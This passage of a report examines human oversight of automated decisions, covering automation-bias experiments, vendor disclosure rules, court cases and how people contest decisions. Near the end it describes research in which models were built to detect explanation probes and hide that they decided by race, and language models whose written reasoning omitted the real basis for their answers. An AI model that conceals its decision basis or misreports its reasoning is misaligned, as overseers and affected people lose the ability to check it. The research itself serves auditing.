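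Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values than the others, so they missed more errors but also overturned fewer right answers, and their accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for the others). An office that requires a written justification for overrides but not for confirmations can expect both d and f to fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. People with a low opinion of AI were more accurate, but most of the scored values were wrong, so suspicion was bound to improve accuracy in this task.

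### Recruiters and loan officers

Several hiring experiments have found that biased recommendations lead to biased choices, but how closely people follow them varies by setting. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 online participants four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two white candidates and two candidates from one other racial group were equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Without recommendations, participants choosing for high-status jobs picked mostly white candidates about 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only those from the other group. When the AI had milder biases, modelled on those of real language models, participants favoured white candidates about as often as it did. Some participants shifted towards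 the recommendations even though they rated them as poor.

The participants had to leave out one of four equally good candidates, so they needed a tie-breaker, and following the AI did not lower the quality of their selection. We therefore cannot use the experiment to estimate d or f, or to learn whether a recruiter would reject a clearly better candidate on the AI's advice. The result is still worrying because each choice could be justified from the candidates' files, so an auditor who checked decisions one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

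*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and staff earned more if they chose someone who had done well. Some staff decided alone, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told staff which kind they had.

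Staff were as reluctant to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion and say they did not observe automation bias. The AI still changed which applicants were chosen. Staff deciding alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

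A reviewer can reject much of a tool's advice and still be influenced by its bias, so a high override rate is poor evidence that review protects people from discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, staff put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, which an employer can write without the vendor's help.

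It is unclear why the professionals resisted the AI more than Wilson's participants did. The professionals had money at stake and a real difference between applicants to look for, and many already used decision software at work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result.

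### Doctors with planted errors

Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can plant errors in cases whose correct answer they know. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other half, whose advice had no planted errors.

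Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they still got about 62% of the altered ones right. That is a serious loss, but most of the errors did not lead to a wrong diagnosis. Some physicians may have avoided the errors because they did not consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants did. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

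*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which can be used to estimate both sides of the inequality. The radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

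Accepting every suggestion would have produced errors in 30% of the test images. The published rates imply that inexperienced readers did worse than this, with errors in about 38% of images, while very experienced readers did only slightly better, at about 29%. If the very experienced readers had behaved the same way with a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would have made errors in about 20% of images. Competent radiologists disagree about neighbouring categories on the scale, so some of these errors are less serious than the word "error" suggests.

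*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study, found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists judging images in their own specialty were more cautious. They relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but relied little on either.

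Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The inequality predicts this pattern, because a more accurate system leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly change.

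All of these experiments may overestimate how well reviewers catch errors, because a third to a half of the advice in them is wrong. An ordinary system may be wrong far less often, and people are more likely to overlook rare things. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

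### Caseworkers, managers and judges

The best-known evidence that staff can resist a faulty score comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Staff could not change the model, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

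That study measured agreement with the score, so it could not show whether each decision was right for the child. Later work in the same county by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation, compared with 9 points under the staff's actual decisions. The smaller gap is further evidence that the staff were not simply copying the score, though it does not show that their decisions were more accurate.

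There is less field evidence from benefits offices. Michigan's staff missed many of the errors in MiDAS cases, but they worked from the software's rules. In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on public-sector decisions, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and did not find that participants deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. The last experiment took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

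Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant over a green one. After the companies adopted the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer, but managers who made more exceptions hired employees who left sooner. The managers may have wanted other qualities, but their overrides did not improve retention, which the test was designed to predict.

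*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. It also describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which a risk score widened the racial disparity in participants' pretrial decisions under some conditions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, most of them no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked.

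That last result matters for any office with several reviewers, because an average can obscure differences between them. A few may make valuable overrides while many others make random ones, even if they all have the same training and authority.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that they give false reassurance. The argument runs roughly as follows:

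1. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies ask of them.
2. Requiring it anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable.
3. It also shifts the blame for failures from the institution and the vendor to frontline staff.
4. An institution should therefore have to justify using the system, and show that its oversight works, before it relies on either.

Green proposes that the public or its representatives then review the justification. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues that institutions should use people as monitors only where evidence shows they prevent harm in the case at hand.

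The first premise is false if it means that people never correct automated outputs well, because the Allegheny staff, the dermatologists and a tenth of the judges did. They had relevant information that the system lacked, or expertise in the task, and an office can try to reproduce those conditions. But Green needs only the weaker premise that nobody may assume review works without checking. The evidence strongly supports this premise. For example, nothing in a job description would have distinguished the good judges from the others.

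Whether oversight legitimises flawed systems depends on what would happen without it. If the city in the invented office example would have bought the fraud score anyway, reviewers who catch half of the wrong flags save about 200 honest people from refusals that appeals alone would not overturn. But if the council approved the purchase only because someone promised that a person would check every flag, the promise partly caused the 240 refusals that remain. Both situations are plausible, and publishing the reviewers' catch rate would help in either, because the council would know that reviewers miss half of the wrong flags when it decides whether to approve the system.

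Human review can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's attention to over-reliance could reflect a choice to tolerate some human error to keep decision-making power with people. An affected person might reasonably prefer to be judged by someone who can listen, even at a slightly higher risk of a mistake. That preference is a weaker justification when the institution makes the choice for them, and it fails if the reviewer merely repeats the machine's answer, since the person then gets neither accuracy nor a human judgment.

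The premise about blame draws on work by Madeleine Clare Elish, who introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for a failure the operator could do little to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her 2019 paper discusses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public attention focused far more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation and displays that had helped confuse them.

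A reviewer of fraud scores could easily be held responsible for a mistake she had neither the information nor the time to find. For example, she might confirm a flag on a seasonal worker, and after a newspaper reports the refusal, the city might announce that "a trained member of staff" made the decision. The vendor knew how the model treats uneven earnings, but she did not, and her managers had set her 60 files a day.

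The AI Act places its oversight duties on vendors and deployers, not on the individual reviewer, but this does not prevent an employer from disciplining her. Elish's point is better read as an argument for matching responsibility to control than for removing the reviewer, because without her the seasonal worker would be refused automatically. The office could adopt a rule against holding reviewers responsible for errors they could not have detected from the file in the time allowed, and keep the records needed to apply it.

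Green's conclusion therefore holds despite the objections to the first premise, and it allows a city to both justify the system and review its outputs. The main difficulty is practical, because a small city cannot run a trial with a thousand participants. But it can have its own reviewers work through old claims with known outcomes before the system goes live, and decide not to launch if the reviewers cannot tell correct flags from incorrect ones.

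### Remedies that researchers have tested

Reviewers cannot anchor on a score they have not seen, but the evidence for having them judge cases first is mixed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases either before or after seeing an AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first.

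The AI in that trial was very good, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so anchoring on it did little harm. Anchoring is a much greater risk in a benefits office whose flags are wrong four times out of five. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people think before they accept a suggestion, for instance by having them decide first. These interfaces reduced over-reliance, but users rated them less favourably than easier ones. An office that chooses a screen layout based on its reviewers' preferences may therefore choose one that encourages over-reliance.

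Judging first also leaves a record that can be used to check whether the AI improved the decision. With such a record, Everett and colleagues found that when physicians revised their answers after reading the AI's analysis, their scores on the final decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the first judgment, the AI's result and the final decision for this purpose. The deployer can keep these records without the vendor's help if staff can open the claim file outside the vendor's software.

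**Planted test cases and feedback.** Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced misses afterwards. The practice made people more willing to report a target, not better at seeing one, so it could also raise f. The study used a laboratory search task, and the method has yet to be tested on benefit claims. An office that tries it should plant known fraudulent claims as well as honest ones, because planting only honest claims would train reviewers to clear everything.

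People may not learn the same lesson from ordinary experience. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by academics in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of the algorithm. Feedback in a benefits office is also lopsided. If only 10% of wrongly refused claimants appeal, a reviewer hears about few of her wrong confirmations, while an audit may reveal a fraud she let through. She would therefore learn to confirm more flags.

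The main argument for giving each reviewer fewer cases is that reviewers cannot check a payslip they have no time to open. Beck and colleagues cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who found that people anchored more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, participants who spent longer missed fewer errors but also overturned more correct values. The slower participants may have been more careful to begin with, and none of these studies randomly gave working reviewers a lighter caseload.

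**Warnings and accuracy ratings.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training received advice from ChatGPT that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the assessments of three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the trial tested both cues together, it is unclear which of them worked. There is also some evidence that a simple warning helps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people classifying tissue samples were less likely to adopt an AI's bias if they had been warned.

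| Remedy | Result so far | Can the deployer do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the score | Mixed; little evidence on advice that is often wrong | Yes, if staff can read the file without the score |
| Planted cases with feedback | Fewer misses in a laboratory search task | Yes, with old claims whose outcome it knows |
| Fewer cases per reviewer | Indirect support from studies of time pressure | Yes |
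| General accuracy figure or warning | Some support, partly in combination with case ratings | Yes, from its own records of past flags |
| Rating of each output by other models | Some support, in combination with an accuracy figure | Only if it can obtain and run other suitable models |

Colorado bans automated help in the reviews that rejected people request, which would probably rule out the last remedy in those reviews. An employer could still use that remedy before making the original decision.

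Most of the others require little beyond staff time. At 20 minutes a file, the invented office's 600 flagged claims would take 200 hours a year, or about five weeks of one person's work.

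## What a reviewer must know when the model is closed

More time with a file helps a reviewer only if she knows how to interpret it. With a closed model, she usually cannot know how it computes a score. She can learn something from the vendor or from tests about how reliable the scores are for different groups and conditions, and the evidence about the person concerned is usually in the office's own files.

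### Which knowledge an override needs

Evidence about the case is enough to review a decision that depends on a fact the reviewer can establish. Suppose the fraud system flags a woman's January benefits because her employer reported wages for the first quarter, but her payslips show that she started work in March. The reviewer can clear the flag without knowing anything about the model, because the claim depends on whether she worked in January. Similarly, if a hiring tool rejects a nurse for lacking a licence, the recruiter can look her up in the public register.

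The evidence often leaves some doubt. Suppose a claimant cannot explain a missing payslip, and such gaps appear in 60% of fraudulent files and 20% of honest ones, whatever the claimant's earnings pattern. A gap then triples the odds of fraud. Among flagged claimants with irregular earnings, 12 are fraudulent and 240 honest, so a gap raises the odds from 12:240 to 36:240, a probability of about 13%. Among other flagged claimants, 108 are fraudulent and 240 honest, so a gap raises the odds from 108:240 to 324:240, or about 57%. Fraud is not certain in either case, but 57% is a much better reason to ask for bank statements. A reviewer who does not know how badly the system handles irregular earnings would treat the two files alike.

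Reviewing a prediction depends even more on knowing how the model behaves. No document in a loan file shows whether the applicant will repay, so a loan officer has to decide how much weight to give the score relative to everything else.

Reviewers rarely need to know how the model works inside, but a single fact about it can be very useful. If Michigan's examiners had understood how averaging wages affected results for people who worked only part of a quarter, they would have known which MiDAS findings to distrust, even without seeing the code.

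Access to the model's weights might not have helped the reviewer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* distinguishes corporate secrecy from a deeper difficulty in understanding models, which affects even open-source ones. Older hiring tools count weighted keywords, so a recruiter can see which words matched. Many newer ones turn the résumé and the job description into long lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. Even if those numbers were published, a recruiter would not learn from them why one applicant ranked above another.

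### What the vendor must hand over

The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the vendor of a high-risk system must put in the instructions for use. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and the deployer must be able to understand it. Colorado's statute requires a shorter list from 1 January 2027, almost a year before the EU duties apply to the uses discussed here.

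| What the reviewer wants to know | AI Act, Article 13 | Colorado statute |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is for | Intended purpose | Intended uses; known harmful or inappropriate uses |
| How often it is wrong | Tested accuracy, the metrics used, and circumstances that may affect accuracy | Known limitations and risks, but no accuracy figure |
| Whether it does worse for some people | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Only where this is a known limitation or risk |
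| What data it uses | Input specifications or other relevant information about the datasets, "when appropriate" | Categories of training data, as far as the vendor knows them |
| How to read and check the output | Help with interpretation "where applicable"; oversight measures | Instructions for use, monitoring and human review |
| Whether it has changed | Changes the vendor planned at the initial assessment | Notice of material updates |

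A correct accuracy figure can still mislead. The fraud system gets 560 of 10,000 claims wrong, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 94.4% accuracy, even though four out of five flags are wrong. A system that never flagged anybody would be more accurate, at 98%. Reviewers in the benefits office need to know what share of flags are correct. Article 13 does not name that metric, so a deployer should ask for it before signing.

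A vendor might test its model by sex and age without considering seasonal workers. Under the qualifications in Article 13, however, they are a group "on which the system is intended to be used", and uneven earnings are arguably a foreseeable circumstance that affects accuracy. The vendor would have trouble defending its failure to mention seasonal workers once customers had reported the problem.

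Colorado's statute is more specific about secrecy. The reviewer must be able to understand the principal factors behind an output, but the vendor does not have to disclose code, weights or "other trade secrets" for that purpose. Exempting code and weights is sensible, since a reviewer can use the fact that uneven deposits raised a score without knowing the coefficient. The exemption for "other trade secrets" is more troublesome, because a vendor could argue that the choice of factors is itself a secret.

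The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, since revised, addressed that argument. A vendor that relied on trade secrecy would still have had to supply enough information to meet its statutory duties, in a form that did not reveal the secret, and cite its legal authority for withholding anything. The draft said that vendors "should" include instructions, as appropriate, for working out the primary factors behind a particular output. A company that built its product on another vendor's covered system would have had to obtain that vendor's documentation and make it available to its own customers.

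The Colorado General Assembly's text requires the vendor to tell the deployer when it withholds information. This requirement appears in the clause on information that deployers need for their own notices to affected people, so it may not cover every gap in the documentation. Even a notice without details is useful, because a reviewer who knows that the vendor has withheld the results for part-time workers can look harder at their files. Without the notice, the reviewer may assume there is no problem.

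Deployers may be held responsible for knowing things that only the vendor knows. Crenshaw objected that Colorado's October draft presumed a deployer knows the source of any information a vendor uses on its behalf. He is probably right that a large lender cannot trace every data broker's suppliers. But the presumption would give the lender a strong reason to ask which databases the score draws on, and its reviewers need to know that to find the original records.

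### When the vendor updates the model

Suppose the office's reviewer knows that flags on irregular earners are nearly always wrong, so she clears them after a brief look. She is right about 240 of the 252 she sees. The vendor then retrains the model, as in the earlier example, so that it wrongly flags only about 27 honest irregular earners while still catching the same 12 frauds. Now 12 of 39 such flags are correct, or about 31%, so the improvement in the model has put her training out of date and made it a bad idea to clear these flags after a brief look.

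*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people learned when to trust a system's advice. An update that made the system more accurate could make the team perform worse if it introduced errors where people had learned to rely on the system. An average accuracy figure for the new version would not reveal this, so the reviewer needs to know which kinds of case the new version handles differently.

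Colorado requires vendors to notify deployers of a "material update", which includes changes to model parameters or default settings that the vendor knows, or should know, are likely to affect outputs materially. Public release notes are enough if the vendor also alerts each deployer directly. The notice must arrive "within a reasonable time", which may be after the update, and the statute does not expressly require it to identify the cases whose outcomes will change. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe changes the vendor planned at the initial assessment. It has no separate notice rule, although instructions that still gave the old version's error rates would no longer be correct.

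To watch for changes in the system, the office can record the version number with every score, if the vendor supplies one, and resubmit a fixed test set of 50 old claims every month. If identical inputs start to produce different scores, something has changed, even if the vendor has sent no notice. Systems built on language models may give different answers to the same input on the same day, so the office would need to run each claim several times and compare the averages. After a change, reviewers should work through some recent cases with known answers before they rely again on what they learned from the old version.

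### Explanation without the algorithm

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered how much a company must reveal about a secret scoring method. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and claimed the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found the explanation inadequate.

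A second court, which had to enforce that finding, appointed an expert to specify what CK should receive. This included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation. She had reason to check it, because the information she had received suggested that her credit was good.

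The CJEU required the company to explain more than it had, but with less mathematics than the expert had required. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) summarises the ruling as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". Under the GDPR's right of access, a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step meets that standard, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

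A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. National law cannot have a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The judgment concerns what a company owes the affected person, and it does not give a deployer a right to information from its vendor. But a benefits office that makes automated decisions with a licensed model may owe the claimant this explanation, so it needs a contract that lets it get one from the vendor. The explanation would also help the office's reviewer, because if she knows that the claimant would not have been flagged if the wages had arrived evenly, she knows what to look for in the payslips.

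### Three courts and three closed systems

Courts have reached different conclusions about public bodies that rely on software they cannot inspect.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered police use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The police used a vendor's software to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer checked any match before anyone intervened. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued that the force had not investigated whether the software made more errors for women or people from ethnic minorities. The vendor would not release details of its training data, for commercial reasons.

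The court thought the secrecy understandable but held that the police still had a duty under equality law to consider the risk of discrimination. The force could not delegate that duty, and it had never tried to verify, either itself or through an independent party, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The officer's check was not enough, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The court also criticized the force's data-protection assessment and the wide discretion officers had over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the system. It did not find that the software was biased.

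*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned scores that could lead to teachers losing their jobs. The school district used software from SAS Institute to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. The district did not have the source code and did not check the scores. It told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score too.

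A federal court in Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The court did not order SAS to open its software. The judge wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify.

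In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis to prison. The court reasoned that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, that the judge had other reasons for the sentence, and that the score was not decisive. It required future reports containing COMPAS scores to include written warnings to judges that the vendor kept the weighting of factors secret, that the scores described groups and not individuals, that some studies had raised concerns about racial disparities, and that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population.

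The outcomes differed partly because the legal questions did. Bridges relied mainly on a duty that public bodies owe before they use a system, while the American plaintiffs complained about the procedure in their own cases. The courts also focused on different kinds of knowledge. The Court of Appeal wanted the police to know how the software behaved across groups, the Texas court wanted teachers to be able to check individual scores, and the Wisconsin court was satisfied that the judge had other evidence about the defendant.

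Loomis is the least convincing of the three. Other evidence can justify setting a score aside, but it doesn't show how much weight to give a score the reviewer keeps. Judges learned from the warning about Wisconsin that nobody had established how well the tool worked on the people they were sentencing. A judge could then ignore the score, but it is hard to see how she could give it the right partial weight. Bridges offers a better rule for a public deployer, because it requires somebody to find out how well the tool works on the people it is used on.

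The Houston scores also show a limit of case evidence. A head teacher who had watched many lessons could give good reasons for keeping a teacher despite a low score. But those observations would not reveal whether SAS had calculated the score correctly, because the district had no independent measure of the same quantity.

### Testing from outside

A deployer can learn a lot about a closed model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. In a paired test, it submits two versions of a case that differ in one respect. The benefits office could copy 100 old claims with steady earnings and change each copy so that the same annual income arrives in a few busy months. If the copies score 20 points higher on average and 30 of them cross the cut-off, the model reacts strongly to the timing of income.

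The paired test can show that the model reacts to uneven income, but not whether that reaction is a mistake, since uneven income might really be a sign of fraud. The altered claim must also be realistic. If the copy shows a hotel worker paid only in winter at a resort that closes in winter, the model may be reacting to the contradiction rather than to the uneven income. Some systems fetch records from outside databases, which will hold nothing about an invented claimant. The office may also need the vendor's permission, and a separate test account to keep fictional claims out of real investigations.

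To check whether the scores are right, the office needs real cases with known outcomes. Suppose staff investigate 100 honest claimants with irregular earnings and 100 honest claimants with ordinary earnings, selected at random, and find that the system flagged 25 of the first group and 3 of the second. Allowing for chance, the true rates probably lie between 17% and 34% for irregular earners and between 1% and 9% for the rest. A small office could therefore detect this fault with 200 files. Missed fraud is much harder to measure. Only 80 of the 9,400 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than two on average, and none about 18% of the time.

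The sample has to include people the system did not flag. In Bridges, a police witness analysed the alerts by sex and ethnicity, but the force had almost immediately deleted the data of everyone who produced no match. It therefore did not know who had walked past the cameras and could not calculate error rates for each group. Past decisions are also a poor substitute for known outcomes, because a refusal that nobody appealed may still be wrong.

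A hospital can use its own records to test a closed model without seeing the code. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the scores of a closed model from Epic with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, while the vendor had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a cut-off within the vendor's recommended range, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

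### Explanations produced after the fact

Many vendors offer a screen that lists the reasons for a score. If the model is complex, a separate program often produces this list. The program may make many small changes to the input, record the resulting scores, and fit a simple formula to them. The list describes that formula, which can differ from the model, especially when the effect of one input depends on others.

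In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, can miss the real basis for a model's decisions. They built models that decided real cases by race. Both methods probe a model with artificial cases that look slightly unnatural, and the models were built to detect these and apply a harmless rule instead. The resulting explanations often pointed to an irrelevant feature and left race out of the main reasons. Few vendors are likely to cheat in this way, but the experiment shows that a plausible list of reasons does not prove how a model treats real people.

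Language models can write reasons for their own decisions, but those reasons are no safer to rely on. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Similarly, when a model writes that an applicant has "limited leadership experience", that may have had little to do with how it ranked the applicant, even if the explanation reads well to a recruiter.

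An accurate explanation can also mislead. Suppose the fraud screen correctly reports that uneven deposits added 30 points to a claimant's score. A hurried reviewer may take that as evidence that the deposits are suspicious, although it shows only how the model scored them. She would do better to use it to decide what to check, and open the payslips for those weeks.

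## How an affected person contests a decision

A claimant contests a decision when she sends in her payslips and asks the office to reverse a refusal. The affected person starts this process after the decision, and the office has to answer her. A reviewer who opens a claimant's payslips because a flag looks doubtful is instead overseeing the system. Oversight may also start with a manager's audit, and the office need not tell any claimant what it found.

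Draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), makes a similar distinction. It uses "human involvement" for a person's part in making a decision and "human intervention" for the review the affected person can demand afterwards. Spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the affected person cannot start one.

Human review of a decision can limit how a person contests it. If a caseworker studies every flag properly, the decision is no longer solely automated, and a benefits claimant loses her data-protection right to contest it. She can normally still appeal under benefits law, but a rejected job applicant may have no similar right.

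### From notice to further appeal

A person has to know about a decision before she can dispute it. The deployer can notify her without the vendor's help, provided it realises that it has made an automated decision. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. The employers did not realise this, so they were unlikely to tell applicants how to object.

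The notice also needs to give reasons that the person can dispute. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill gives the example of an employer that tells an applicant it considered "employment information". That gives the applicant nothing to dispute. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record, or argue that the employer wrongly excluded an earlier job.

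Thornhill also separates the factors that produced a score from the institution's reasons for acting on it. In the benefits office, the factor might be uneven deposits, and the reason might be a suspicion that the claimant worked in weeks for which she claimed benefits. She can't dispute that her deposits are uneven, but she can rebut the suspicion with payslips. The office can state its own reason without the vendor, but it usually needs the vendor to identify the factor. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a deployer that could not explain how the system influenced the decision did not comply with its duty to inform.

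The next step is to see the data and correct anything false. The office can open and correct its own records, but if the vendor's system fetched a record from an outside database, the claimant may have to go to whoever holds it. Colorado's October draft would have required the deployer to list those third parties within 15 days and explain how to approach each one. Crenshaw wanted the deployer to name only the company that gave it the data. That would be easier for deployers, but an applicant could have to trace the data through several brokers to find the one that made the mistake. The August draft had a useful rule for such cases. If the deployer had not obtained the data from the person and had no documents to support it, her word was enough to establish that it was wrong.

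Correcting data helps only when the data are wrong. The August draft defined reconsideration after a correction as rerunning the decision process with the correct data, which a deployer can do if the vendor lets it resubmit a case. A second run would return the same score for a seasonal worker whose earnings record was already accurate.

A person contesting a decision needs to be able to submit new evidence. In its draft, the ICO tells reviewers to consider what the person provides as well as the data the system used. The deployer can accept new evidence without the vendor's help, because a reviewer can read a payslip outside the vendor's software even if the software has no field for it.

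A different person should then make a fresh decision. The GDPR and its UK version do not expressly require a new reviewer, though Colorado's August draft generally did. The deployer can arrange this through staffing. In a small office, for example, two caseworkers could review each other's refusals. The draft also required an answer that gave the reviewer's reasons and addressed the evidence, "not a recitation of the ADMT's general logic" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology). A reply that the system "assesses many indicators of risk" would not meet this requirement.

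The remedy depends on what the person lost. A benefits office can pay arrears, but an employer that wrongly screened out an applicant may have filled the job before the review ends. It could offer her an interview for the next vacancy, but that is a lesser remedy. Suspending the decision during the review prevents some of this loss. The deployer needs the vendor's help to provide a remedy only if the vendor's software controls the payment or has passed the result to others.

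If the deployer still refuses, an affected person in the EU can complain to the data-protection authority or sue, and a benefits claimant can usually also appeal to a tribunal or court. The tribunal can often decide from the payslips without evidence from the vendor, but it would need that evidence to decide whether the model discriminates.

### What the laws give the person

| Right | What the person can demand | Time limit | Main limit |
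|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision | One month, extendable by two | Solely automated decisions only |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The same, plus information about the decision | One month, extendable by two | Solely automated decisions only |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | No right to a new decision |
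| Colorado statute | Notice, correction of data, and human review | 30 days for the notice | Review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
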